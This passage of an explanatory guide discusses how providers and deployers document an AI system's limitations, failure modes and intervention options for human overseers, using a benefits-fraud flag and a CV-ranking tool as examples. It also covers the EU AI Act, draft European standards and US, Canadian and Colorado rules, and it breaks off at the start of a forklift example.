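# Documenting an AI System's Limitations for the People Who Oversee Its Outputs

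## Who writes the documentation and who relies on it

Documentation of an AI system's limitations describes where the system performs badly, how its outputs go wrong and what a person can do about a wrong one. It matters most to people who have to act on the outputs, such as a clinician with a marked-up scan or a judge with a risk score. These people often have a legal duty to oversee the system as well as use it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. They say a person can intervene only with enough understanding to recognise the need and enough control to act on it. Documentation can supply much of that understanding. It also affects control, because people who do not know they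 may override an output are unlikely to try.

The European Union's AI Act defines two of the parties involved. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has another firm develop it, and supplies it under its own name or trademark. A deployer, such as a hospital, bank or public agency, uses the system under its own authority. The overseer is the person in the deployer's organisation who acts on the output and may reject it. Before the 2026 amendments, none of the Act's 68 definitions covered this role.

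### A flagged claim

In a hypothetical case, a caseworker in a city benefits office opens a self-employed joiner's claim for housing support. The screen shows "probable fraud" and a score next to his name. She must decide whether to stop his payment. He may miss his rent if she stops it and the flag is wrong, but the city will probably not recover the money if she pays a fraudulent claim.

Most of what she would want to know is in somebody else's hands.

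| What she would want to know | Who holds the answer |
|---|---|
| What the model predicts: proven fraud, a mismatch between records, or resemblance to claims that investigators once pursued | The developer, who chose what the model should predict |
| How many flagged claims turn out to be fraudulent | The provider, for its test data; the benefits office, for its own claims, if it keeps count |
| Whether anyone tested the system on self-employed people | The developer and the provider |
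| Which entries in the file raised the score | The provider, who decides whether the screen shows them |
| Whether the income records are up to date | The office's IT department |
| Whether she may pay despite the flag, and who answers for the decision | Her managers |
| Why the joiner's deposits vary from month to month | The joiner, who has the invoices |

The caseworker can get the invoices with one phone call, but no one further up the chain can get them. Good documentation would help her see that she should ask for the invoices.

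### From the developer to the caseworker

Suppose the city bought the flagging system from a software firm (the provider), which had bought the scoring model inside it from a smaller developer. Information about the model then has to pass through four groups of people.

Knowledge of a limitation can be lost before it leaves the developer's team. The team trained and tested the model on past claims from employees with monthly payslips, because another office handled the self-employed at the time. Everyone on the team knows this, so, understandably, no one writes it down. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed forms of documentation and 22 empirical studies of documentation in practice. They found that developers short of time leave questions blank, copy text from other systems' documentation, or record what is most useful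 to themselves and omit what an outsider would need. Reconstructing details that nobody recorded during development is slow and prone to error.

The obstacles between developer and provider are partly commercial. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a proposal from IBM for standard documents about AI services, accepts that a supplier may withhold some details from competitors. Its example, a commercial service that detects fraud in health insurance claims, is close to the caseworker's system. The supplier does not reveal the algorithm, but *FactSheets* would still expect it to name the class of algorithm and provide sample outputs with explanations. This is tolerable for the caseworker, since the algorithm would help her little. She would lose far more if the supplier also kept the make-up of its test data secret.

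Arnold and colleagues also point out that a service may combine models and datasets from several organisations, so its supplier has to collect the facts from each of them. They add that a system built from safe components may itself be unsafe. Even a complete and honest account of the scoring model would therefore not cover the threshold above which the software firm shows a flag, or the firm's choice of the words "probable fraud" over, say, "check income".

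A team that relies on another organisation's model can seldom talk to the people who built it, as Winecoff and Bogen observe, so whatever is missing or confusing in the document stays that way. Developers far from the place of use also struggle to describe the risks there. The software firm might write that it validated the system "on claimants with regular earnings", which is true, but a procurement officer could read that without thinking of joiners. The AI Act will require instructions that are "comprehensible to deployers", in the wording on RGPD's *Article 13* page. This duty applies from 2 December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. The deployer is the city, so on a plain reading, a text that the city's data specialists understand could meet that standard even if the caseworker cannot understand it.

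The last handover takes place within the city administration. Under the Act, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a trade article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complains that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. This is one practitioner's impression, given without figures, but it is easy to picture a caseworker who is named on the chart under "human oversight" and cannot open the procurement folder containing the provider's instructions.

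Information should also go from the people who rely on the documentation back to those who write it. Gaube and colleagues describe layers of oversight in which people who check single outputs report what they cannot resolve to others, who monitor the system over many cases and can have it redesigned or retrained. After a dozen cases involving joiners and taxi drivers, the caseworker may know more about this particular weakness than anyone at the software firm. If the city has no way to pass on her reports, the next edition of the instructions will still omit the weakness.

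### The documents and their readers

The technical documentation, the longest of the documents, is a file that the provider keeps for authorities and assessors. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists its contents under the AI Act, including the system's accuracy for specific groups of people, its foreseeable unintended outcomes, datasheets on the training data, signed and dated test reports, and a basic description of the screen that the deployer's staff will see. The file should state in full that the test data held no self-employed claimants, but the caseworker will not normally see it.

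The instructions for use are part of that file, and the provider also gives them to the deployer. Under the Act's definition, they inform the deployer of, in particular, the system's intended purpose and proper use. Their likely readers in the city are the manager responsible for the system and perhaps a lawyer, so the provider needs to word the same fact differently for them: no one has tested the system on self-employed claimants, and staff should not suspend such a claim just because the system flags it.

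A model card is much shorter. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a one- or two-page record of a model's intended uses, its test results for different groups, and its caveats. It describes a model, which may be only one part of the system the deployer installs. In the invented case, the small developer would write the card and the software firm would read it. If the developer published it, a determined caseworker could find it too, but it would not include the threshold the firm chose later.

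An on-screen notice beside the output is the only text certain to be in front of the caseworker when she makes a decision. It has room for perhaps a dozen words, such as "Self-employed claimant: score not tested for this group." Gaube and colleagues argue that monitoring can succeed only if relevant information is accessible and timely and overseers can notice and interpret it, which poor interfaces and lack of time can prevent. Caseworkers would probably soon stop reading a notice that appeared on every claim.

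Overseers get training material before they handle any claims. The deployer can write it to fit its own procedures, include a joiner's file as a worked example, and name the person to call. But a caseworker who took the course in March may not remember the example in November, and by then the provider may have changed the model.

Winecoff and Bogen conclude that no single document can serve all these readers equally well, partly because people can act only within their roles. A compliance team cannot alter the code, and a caseworker cannot retrain a model, so a limitation is useful to her when it comes with something she can do about it. But separate documents take time to maintain and become inconsistent with each other, and staff may not know which one is authoritative. If the software firm corrects its instructions while the city keeps using last year's slides, the caseworker will follow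 the slides.

### The basic terms

The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind for the system, including the context and conditions of that use. If the caseworker's system is meant "to select claims for review by trained staff", stopping a payment on the flag alone falls outside that purpose. The AI Act's definition, as the European Commission reproduces it, draws on the provider's sales materials as well as its instructions and technical documentation. A brochure that promises to "stop fraud before it is paid" could therefore conflict with careful instructions. The Act uses a separate term, reasonably foreseeable misuse, for uses that depart from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour. A hurried caseworker treating a flag as a finding would probably count.

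A limitation is a condition under which the system performs worse or hasn't been tested. A failure mode is a particular way in which an output goes wrong. The two are easy to confuse, and the joiner's claim shows why an author should keep them separate. "Untested on self-employed applicants" is a limitation. It applies to every self-employed claimant, including those the system scores correctly, and doesn't indicate which way the errors run. "Treats irregular income as a sign of concealment" is a failure mode that leads towards false accusation and leaves a trace in the file that the caseworker can look for.

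A limitation and a failure mode also call for different responses. If she knows only the limitation, she should give the score less weight whether it is high or low, and be less reassured when a self-employed claim isn't flagged. If she knows the failure mode, she can check the deposits against the invoices and clear the joiner in ten minutes. Either can occur without the other. The system might merge the records of two claimants with the same name, a failure mode unrelated to untested groups, and when no one has tested a group, no one can yet list the failures to expect in it. Testing may turn a limitation into a known failure mode, or remove it.

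Existing templates do not always separate limitations from failure modes. The template that Gaube and colleagues propose for describing oversight has a single field for "known limitations or failure modes", which they explain as conditions under which the system may underperform. Someone could fill it in by naming a condition without describing how the system fails under it. Mitchell and colleagues' sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs includes both. One of its caveats is a limitation, that the evaluation did not cover race or skin type. Its test results show a failure mode: an unusually large share of the older men the model labels as smiling are not smiling.

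An intervention option is something the overseer can do about an output or the system. Gaube and colleagues mention correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case and escalating a decision. The caseworker might dismiss the flag and pay, keep paying while she asks for invoices, or pass the file to an investigator. Each is an option only if the software permits it and her managers have given her the authority.

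Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. It can lead the caseworker to stop the joiner's payment because the screen shows a flag, despite the evidence in his file, or to approve a claim with a forged payslip because no flag appears.

Appropriate reliance means accepting the outputs that are right and rejecting those that are wrong. A caseworker who dismissed every fraud flag would avoid the first kind of automation bias but still do her job badly, because she would pay fraudulent claims along with honest ones. A warning that only makes her distrust the system may therefore do as much harm as good, and she needs one that helps her tell which flagged claims are honest and which are fraudulent.

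### Where the forms came from

Three of the best-known forms of AI documentation appeared within months of one another in 2018. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) modelled *Datasheets for Datasets* on the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They wrote mainly for the people who create datasets and the people who use them, but hoped that policy makers, consumer advocates and affected communities might also benefit. Their questions include whether a dataset is a sample of a larger set, whether the sample is representative and, if it is not, why not. In the invented case, an honest answer from the developer would have revealed at the start that self-employed claimants were missing.

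IBM's FactSheets followed that August. IBM modeled them on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which suppliers in telecommunications and other industries give assurance that their own products meet a standard. The supplier would complete the FactSheet, voluntarily at first, and the customer would examine it. Arnold and colleagues mainly had other technical people in mind as customers, writing that the consumers of an AI service "tend to be developers".

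Model cards came in October, with the widest audience of the three. Mitchell and colleagues list seven kinds of reader: machine learning practitioners, model developers, software developers, policymakers, organisations considering the technology, individuals with some knowledge of machine learning, and people affected by a model. The list includes the benefits office and the joiner but not the caseworker, although the paper names models for determining government benefits among those suited to the framework. One of its two sample cards comes close to her position. It covers a model that scores online comments for toxicity, lists supporting human moderators as an intended use and rules out fully automated moderation. It contains no guidance for moderators on when to disregard a score.

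The omission is understandable because all three forms were designed to prevent people from building something unsuitable with a dataset, a model or a service, and those people are mostly developers. Even Gaube and colleagues' oversight template, which has fields for the overseer's competence, authority and responsibilities, lists its intended users as developers, deployers, auditors, regulators and researchers. Mitchell and colleagues left it to future work to find out how different readers interpret and use the information on a card.

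## What laws and standards require the documentation to say

Datasheets, FactSheets and model cards began as voluntary proposals, so a supplier who left out an awkward limitation broke no rule. The AI Act changes this for high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate with examples. It may be a product, or a product's safety component, that needs an outside assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices do. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III, such as deciding who receives essential public benefits. The caseworker's fraud flag would probably fall under Annex III, since the city uses it to decide whether to keep paying benefits.

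The duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027. The Omnibus seems not to have changed the wording of Article 13, which covers instructions for use. In its consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the Commission marks passages that the Omnibus changed, and none are in this article.

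The Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, help a provider work out whether its system is high-risk, but they do not interpret the documentation duties that follow if it is. Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on those duties too. As of early October 2026, it appears to have published none on Article 13 or on Article 14, which covers human oversight, so providers have to work from the text of the Act.

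### The minimum contents of the instructions

Article 13(3) lists the minimum that the instructions for use must contain. The first item is the provider's identity and contact details, which the benefits office can use to report problems, such as those involving joiners and taxi drivers.

The intended purpose comes next, and most of the other items depend on it. If a manager proposes stopping payments based on the flag alone, the caseworker can object by citing an entry that limits the flag to selecting claims for review, but not one as broad as "to support fraud prevention".

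The provider must then state the level of accuracy that it tested for and that the deployer can expect, along with the metrics used. It must do the same for robustness (roughly, how well the system copes with errors and unusual inputs) and for cybersecurity. The Act lets the provider choose the metric, and a poor choice can make the figure useless to an overseer. If 4% of claims are fraudulent, for example, a system that never flags a claim is 96% accurate but finds no fraud. The caseworker would learn more from the share of flagged claims that turn out to be fraudulent, but no item requires the provider to give her that figure.

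The same item covers known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy, so limitations belong there. An entry such as "accuracy may fall where income varies from month to month" would let the caseworker give the joiner's score less weight. She also needs to know how the system tends to fail in those circumstances, but nothing in Article 13(3) expressly requires the provider to describe failure modes. A provider could therefore list irregular income without saying that the system tends to treat it as a sign of concealment.

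Separately, the provider must describe circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when people use the system as intended and when they misuse it in foreseeable ways. For the fraud flag, an honest entry would mention that hurried staff may treat the flag as a finding of fraud. The caseworker might recognise how she sometimes works in that description, but it would probably be more useful to her manager, who sets the number of claims she has to close each day.

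Several items help with reading a single output:

- *Explanations.* Where applicable, the provider describes what the system can do to explain its output. The caseworker would learn whether she can call up the entries that raised the score or has to guess at them.
- *Performance for particular groups.* When appropriate, the provider reports how well the system performs for specific groups on whom it intends the system to be used. If the false alarm rate for people under 25 is twice the average, she has a reason to look harder at the evidence before she suspends a young claimant's payment.
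- *Input data.* When appropriate, the provider specifies the data the system needs, or gives other relevant information about the training, validation and testing data. If the specification calls for income records no more than 60 days old, she can check the date on the joiner's record and disregard the score if it is too old.
- *Interpretation.* Where applicable, the provider adds information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This is the natural place to explain that "probable fraud" means "resembles claims that investigators once pursued", and it is also where a careful provider could put failure modes.

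The joiner's problem doesn't fit neatly into this list. The developer never tested the model on self-employed people, so the provider has no performance figure to report for them and could leave the entry on groups blank. It could disclose the gap under testing data, but that item applies only "when appropriate". The item on circumstances that may affect accuracy fits better because it has no such qualifier. A missing test is surely a foreseeable reason for the stated accuracy not to hold, although a provider could argue that it has no evidence of any drop.

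The remaining items concern the system over time. The provider must list changes to the system and its performance that it had planned by the initial conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the legal requirements before it is sold or used. If the list includes retraining every January, the caseworker knows that what she learned about the flag in the autumn may no longer hold in February. This requirement does not cover changes the provider plans later, but the instructions must still stay correct.

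Human oversight measures, including technical aids for interpreting outputs, are a separate item in the documentation. This item is the document's most direct link to the overseer. For example, an entry might require a second look at any suspension based mainly on the system's score, so a caseworker could ask for one without seeming slow.

The provider must also state the system's expected lifetime, the hardware it needs, and what maintenance it requires and how often. This is mostly for the IT department, but if the instructions call for quarterly updates and the last one was in March, an overseer has grounds to ask in October whether anyone still vouches for the system's scores.

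Finally, where relevant, the instructions describe how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the system's logs. If the joiner appeals in the spring, the logs may show what score the caseworker saw and which records produced it. They could also show how often staff were right to dismiss a flag, evidence the software firm would need to correct its instructions.

### Concise, complete, correct and clear

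Article 13(2) requires the instructions to include "concise, complete, correct and clear information" that is also relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers, but these requirements conflict in practice.

The obvious conflict is between being concise and being complete. Suppose the software firm measured error rates for 30 groups of claimants and found that 11 groups had rates noticeably above average. Few people in the benefits office will read a complete table with 30 rows. A sentence naming only the three worst groups is concise, but it leaves out the other eight, whose claims the office handles every week.

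Clarity and correctness can also conflict. Suppose a system has not been tested on self-employed claimants. "The system works badly for self-employed claimants" is clear, but nobody knows whether it is true. "Performance on self-employed claimants has not been established" is correct, but a hurried reader could take it for a formality. The provider can be both clear and correct by adding to the second statement what staff should do about the gap.

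Article 13(1) gives some guidance on how much information is enough by tying the type and degree of transparency to the provider's and the deployer's other obligations under the Act. On that reading, information is complete when the deployer can use it to interpret outputs, assign oversight and monitor the system properly, and anything beyond that can go into the technical file. Recital 72, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, suggests including examples of limitations and of intended and precluded uses where appropriate. A worked example of a joiner's claim might be more useful than the 30-row table.

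The Act also allows a digital format, so a provider can put a short warning first and the full table one click away. This seems the most sensible way to be both concise and complete, but somebody still has to decide which few limitations appear on the first screen. Providers may well err on the side of length, because an authority can prove an omission by pointing to the missing fact but would have to argue that 60 pages were too many.

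### From the instructions to the overseer

Article 13 covers what the deployer can understand, while Article 14 covers the people who oversee the system. Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply the system so that these people can, as appropriate and proportionate, have the knowledge described in points (a) to (c) and reject an output or stop the system as described in the later points.

Under point (a), overseers must be able to properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. A text written for the city's data specialists might satisfy Article 13, and point (a) partly closes that gap. If the provider relies on documents to meet point (a), some of them must be suitable for the overseer to read or for the city to turn into training.

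Point (b) requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on outputs, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. Article 13(3) does not mention automation bias by name, so it most likely belongs in the entry on oversight measures. An entry that identifies where over-reliance is likely with the particular system would be more useful than a general warning about automation bias, which a provider could copy in and claim to have done its duty. For example, the entry could explain that staff may skip the payslip check when a claim has a low score, even though the score does not measure whether payslips are forged.

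Point (c) concerns interpreting the output correctly, taking into account the tools available. This makes the qualifier "where applicable" in Article 13 harder to exploit, because a provider who supplies a score without explaining what it means can hardly claim that a caseworker is able to interpret it.

Article 26, as the European Commission reproduces it, requires the deployer to assign competent, trained and properly supported people to oversee the system, and to take technical and organisational measures to use it according to the instructions. The provider's instructions therefore have some legal force within the city. If they require staff to ask self-employed claimants for invoices before suspending a payment, the city has to make sure staff do so. A manager who leaves them no time to phone claimants is creating a legal problem as well as treating claimants unfairly.

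This also gives the provider a reason to write defensively, because the deployer will have to answer for each use the provider excludes and each check it prescribes. A provider could protect itself by excluding every claimant with unusual income, while the city goes on running the system on all its claims because it bought the system for that purpose. Article 26 still leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures the provider indicates.

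Several other duties in Article 26 depend on good instructions:

- The deployer must ensure that input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The city can hardly do this for its income records without the provider's specification.
- It must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If it has reason to think that use in accordance with them may present a risk within the meaning of the Act, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority and suspend use. Following the instructions is therefore no excuse for carrying on once the caseworker's reports show a pattern of honest people losing their rent money.
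- It must keep logs under its control for a period that suits the intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A city that deletes them after exactly six months may have nothing left to show a joiner whose appeal takes eight.
- It must use the information from Article 13 in its data protection impact assessment, where the law requires one, and must tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about them.

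On several subjects, Annex IV requires the provider to include more in the technical documentation than Article 13 requires it to tell the deployer.

| Subject | Instructions for use | Technical documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The expected level and the metrics | Also why these metrics are appropriate for the system |
| Groups of people | Performance for specific groups, when appropriate | Degrees of accuracy for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used |
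| Harm | Circumstances that may lead to risks | Foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk |
| Training data | Relevant information, when appropriate | Where relevant, datasheets on provenance, selection, labelling and cleaning |
| Oversight | The measures | An assessment of the measures needed |

The first row matters most for the caseworker. A provider who has to justify "96% accurate" to an assessor may notice that accuracy is a poor metric for rare fraud, and may then choose a better one for the instructions, which would help her even if she never sees the file. The wording on groups is also stricter for the file than for the instructions. A provider that has already worked out the error rate for young claimants for the authorities would need a good reason to say that it is inappropriate to give that rate to the people who decide on young claimants' payments.

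### The draft European standards

The Act's wording is general, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to make it specific. The European Commission's question-and-answer page *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* explains that once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that a system complying with it meets the corresponding requirements unless they can prove otherwise. Publication by CEN and CENELEC does not create this presumption, because the Commission must first review each standard against the Act and decide whether to submit it for citation.

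The standards closest to this subject are in the prEN 18229 series, the AI trustworthiness framework ("prEN" marks a draft). Catalogue entries differ on which part covers transparency, apparently because the committee has rearranged the series more than once. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) listed logging, transparency and human oversight under Part 1 in an early entry, but in March 2026 it listed transparency and human oversight under Part 3. On the project page for Part 2 at the German institute, DIN, the title still includes "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract is about transparency.

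The most recent list, in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet that Luxembourg's standards body issued in July, gives logging as Part 1, transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3, all still under development. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* also has transparency as Part 2, and another StandICT.eu entry puts accuracy in Part 4, which would explain the leftover title at DIN. The transparency part should matter most for Article 13, but it seems to be the furthest behind. DIN dates its draft edition January 2027, eleven months before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

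The standard on human oversight is further along. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of draft Part 3 came out on 7 August 2026, with a public enquiry until 7 October. DIN sells the draft from €105.20 and offers only the table of contents for free. The headings follow Article 14 fairly closely. They include "Awareness of automation bias", "Output interpretation support for designated persons" and "Training material for designated persons". Others cover testing for automation bias and the functions for intervening. "Reaction timeframe" and "Overload and conflict" are also headings, though Article 14 does not name either matter.

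The clause on documentation has one heading for instructions for use and another for technical documentation. These headings show what the clause covers but not how demanding it is. The clause starts on page 26 and the annex after it starts on page 28, so documentation takes up about two pages of the 29-page draft.

The public sample of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the logging draft, from May 2026, also has a heading on instructions for use, and another on events that help the deployer monitor the system. A provider will probably have to assemble its instructions from several standards, with the logging parts in one and the oversight parts in another, and then edit them into a concise text.

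In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional procedure under which a draft with a positive enquiry result skips the formal vote, and the committee addresses the enquiry comments in the next version. If this procedure applies to the oversight draft, a hospital or benefits office that found a weakness in it this autumn may have to wait until the second edition for a correction.

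Two international standards are closer to finished. ISO/IEC 12792, a taxonomy of the information people may need about an AI system, its models and its datasets, came out in November 2025, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it unchanged as a European standard. The European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2025), lists separate headings for intended purposes, capabilities, functional limitations, recommended uses and precluded uses, all on a single page. It also has headings for human factors and for biases and limitations in data, but none for failure modes. A procurement officer could use the list to check that a contract covers functional limitations, but the taxonomy would not settle how much a supplier has to write about them.

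ISO/IEC 42105 offers guidance on human oversight for organisations of all kinds, throughout a system's life cycle. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* shows that a ballot on the draft opened in November 2025. By June 2026 it had left that stage, but one ISO entry listed it as a final draft awaiting approval and another as under publication. Luxembourg's list of standards still showed it as under development in July. Even once published, it will be guidance, so following it would not give an organisation any presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

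### Rules outside the EU

In the United States, software that advises clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised in January 2026, explains this condition. It recommends that suppliers disclose the software's intended use, users and patients, its inputs, and a plain-language account of the underlying logic, data and validation. It also recommends pointing out when an individual patient's data are missing or unexpected. This last recommendation is more specific than anything in Article 13(3) because it concerns the particular case the overseer is reviewing, just as a notice that the joiner's income record is out of date would.

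The incentive also differs from the European one, since a US supplier discloses to keep its software outside the device rules, whereas the AI Act requires disclosure because the system is high-risk. For software that is a device, the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software functions in January 2025. It recommends that the labelling explain how the device uses AI, its inputs and outputs, its performance and its known limitations, and suggests a model card as one way to present this. Both documents are recommendations, and a manufacturer may satisfy the law in another way.

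Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making places the duties on federal departments, which the AI Act would call deployers. A department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the results before it puts a system into production. The assessment assigns an impact level from I to IV, and the requirements for staff rise with it. The lower levels require documentation on the system's design and functionality, higher levels require training courses, and the top level requires recurring courses with proof of completion. Documentation alone is therefore sufficient preparation only where the stakes are fairly low. The Directive affects suppliers through contracts, because a department that licenses proprietary software must secure the right to access and test it.

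In the US, the Office of Management and Budget, part of the President's office, set rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI in memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025). AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Agencies must test these systems before deployment, write an impact assessment covering their intended purpose and data quality, and train their operators. The memorandum has no equivalent of Article 13(3), which lists the information every supplier must provide, so an agency gets only what it thinks to ask for in the contract.

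Colorado came closest to the European model. Its 2024 act on high-risk AI, as first passed, required developers to give deployers documentation of the system's known or reasonably foreseeable limitations, how they had evaluated it, and its purpose, intended uses and intended outputs. It also required them to explain how a person should and should not use the system, and how to monitor it, when it is a substantial factor in a consequential decision. These requirements are closer to what the caseworker needs than anything in the US federal memoranda. But in 2025 the legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026 to allow time for revisions, so the 2024 wording may not reflect developers' current duties.

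### Models without a single purpose

All these rules work best for a system with one job. A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, has many, and Annex XII of the AI Act sets separate documentation requirements for its provider. These have applied to new models since August 2025. The provider must tell firms that build the model into their own systems which tasks it is intended for, which kinds of system it can go into, and what its acceptable use policy is. The provider must also describe to them the model's architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, the technical means needed to integrate it and, where applicable, the training, testing and validation data.

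Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires model providers to give firms that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations well and to meet their own obligations. Annex XII, which lists the minimum contents of that information, has no entry for limitations, and providers largely decide how to meet the requirement. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk, so a software firm that builds on a free model may have no legal claim to any such document.

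OMB's memorandum M-26-04, from December 2025, takes a similar approach to language models. Agencies that buy one must obtain at least an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; resources for end users; and a way to report outputs that breach the memorandum's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A vendor could therefore supply everything on the list but concentrate on political bias, while a caseworker would be more interested in whether the model leaves things out.

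The lists for general-purpose models are vague about limitations partly out of reluctance and partly because a limitation can only be measured for a specified job, set of users and set of cases. The provider of a fraud score can count the errors in a sample of past claims, but the provider of a language model would have to do this for summarising benefit claims, translating tenancy agreements, drafting appeals and thousands of other tasks, in dozens of languages. It can truthfully write that the model sometimes makes things up, but that warning applies equally to every output, so it doesn't help an overseer tell a good summary from a bad one.

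The finished system's behaviour also depends on choices that the model's provider never sees. Suppose the software firm adds a language model to summarise each claimant's file for the caseworker. The firm writes the prompt, decides which documents to include, and cuts the file off at a certain length. If the joiner's invoices are at the end of a long file, the summary may omit them, and the provider could not have predicted this in the model card.

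The firm could find this out in a week by comparing a few hundred summaries with the files. Once it puts the summariser into a high-risk system under its own name, it is the provider of that system and must give the city all the information listed in Article 13(3). It can reuse the model description that Annex XII requires, but it will have to establish for itself the limitations that matter to the caseworker. The model's provider may rule out this use in its acceptable use policy, which is easier than testing for it but leaves a firm that goes ahead anyway with no information about how the model fails.

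## Documenting the ways a person can intervene

A warning that an output may be wrong helps only a reader who can do something about the output. Suppose a recruiter uses a tool that ranks applicants by how well their CVs match a job. According to the instructions, the tool reads two-column CVs badly, and the applicant in 212th place has one, so the recruiter has good reason to doubt that rank. But if she doesn't know that she may move the applicant up, or that the tool emails a rejection to everyone below 50th place at six o'clock, she will probably leave the list alone, and the applicant will be rejected despite the warning.

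Gaube and colleagues set two preconditions for intervening. The overseer must be able to act, which takes permission, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation. The action must also be available and still worth taking, given the effort, cost and urgency. An instruction such as "Staff may override the ranking" covers only permission. Recital 73 in the AI Act's non-binding preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also calls for mechanisms that help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene".

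### Five things an overseer can do

The binding text is in Article 14(4). According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, point (d) says overseers must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under point (e), they must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Both points apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider may presumably omit an option that makes no sense for its system, but it should tell the deployer if it does.

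A summary can easily omit the Act's words "in any particular situation". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) paraphrases the duty as being able to override decisions "when necessary". A provider could turn that paraphrase into a short list of permitted exceptions. Under the Act's wording, the recruiter's reason for overriding a decision shouldn't have to be on such a list.

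Article 14 does not define its verbs. The contents page that DIN publishes for the draft standard on human oversight has separate headings for "Disregard", "Override", "Reverse" and "Safe state transition", but no definitions, so the distinctions below follow the ordinary meaning of the words. The second example is a driverless warehouse forklift watched by a floor supervisor, chosen because it can hurt someone within seconds and assumed to count as high-risk too.

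**Not using the system** is a choice a person makes before there is any output. For example, the recruiter reads the 12 applications for a specialist post herself, or the supervisor keeps the forklift parked while visitors tour the warehouse. The draft has no separate heading for this option. A recruiter with 900 applications and no other way to sort them has it only in theory, so the document should explain how the work continues without the system.

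**Disregarding** an output means deciding without it but leaving it in place. The recruiter can invite the woman in 212th place to an interview despite her rank, but the software that sends rejections still has that rank, so she may receive an invitation and a rejection on the same day. The document therefore has to list where else the output goes. This option barely exists for the forklift, because the supervisor can disregard an "aisle clear" message on her screen but not a turn the truck is already making.

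**Overriding** replaces the output with the person's version, which the system then uses. If the recruiter moves the applicant to 10th place, the rejection software uses the new place. The document should also specify how long an override lasts. If the tool ranks everyone again overnight when new applications arrive, the applicant may be back in 212th place by morning, and the recruiter has no reason to check.

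**Reversing** means undoing an output that has already taken effect. The recruiter can withdraw a rejection, but by then the applicant may have accepted another job. The forklift can return a pallet to its shelf but cannot undo an injury. The document should distinguish the effects the system reverses from those people have to correct themselves.

**Stopping** affects the whole system, and the safe state depends on what the system is doing. A forklift that cuts its power with a heavy pallet three metres up may be more dangerous than one that lowers the load first. Software has a similar problem with half-finished work. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents 488 questions for providers of recruitment tools, drawn up with developers and compliance staff at a bank. One asks how the provider handles cases processed before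 a malfunction halted the system. If a recruiter stops the tool after it has ranked 400 of 900 applicants, she needs to know whether those ranks still count.

Entries for the CV tool might look like this:

| Option | Who may use it, and how | By when | What happens next | What cannot be undone | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not use | Any recruiter; switch ranking off for the vacancy | Before applications close | Applications appear in order of arrival | Nothing | Hiring manager, who must allow reading time |
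| Disregard | Any recruiter; select "decide manually" | 18:00 the same day | The rank stays; the tool holds the rejection email | Decisions colleagues have already based on the rank | Colleagues on the same vacancy |
| Override | Any recruiter; enter a new place | 18:00 the same day | The new place survives later rankings | Rejections sent on the old ranking | No one; the log records it |
| Reverse | Lead recruiter; select "withdraw rejection" | Before someone fills the post | The applicant returns to the list | Another job the applicant has accepted | The applicant and the tool's administrator |
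| Stop | Lead recruiter or administrator; select "pause" | Any time; takes a minute | Emails stop; existing ranks await review | Emails already sent | All recruiters and the provider |

The forklift needs different ones:

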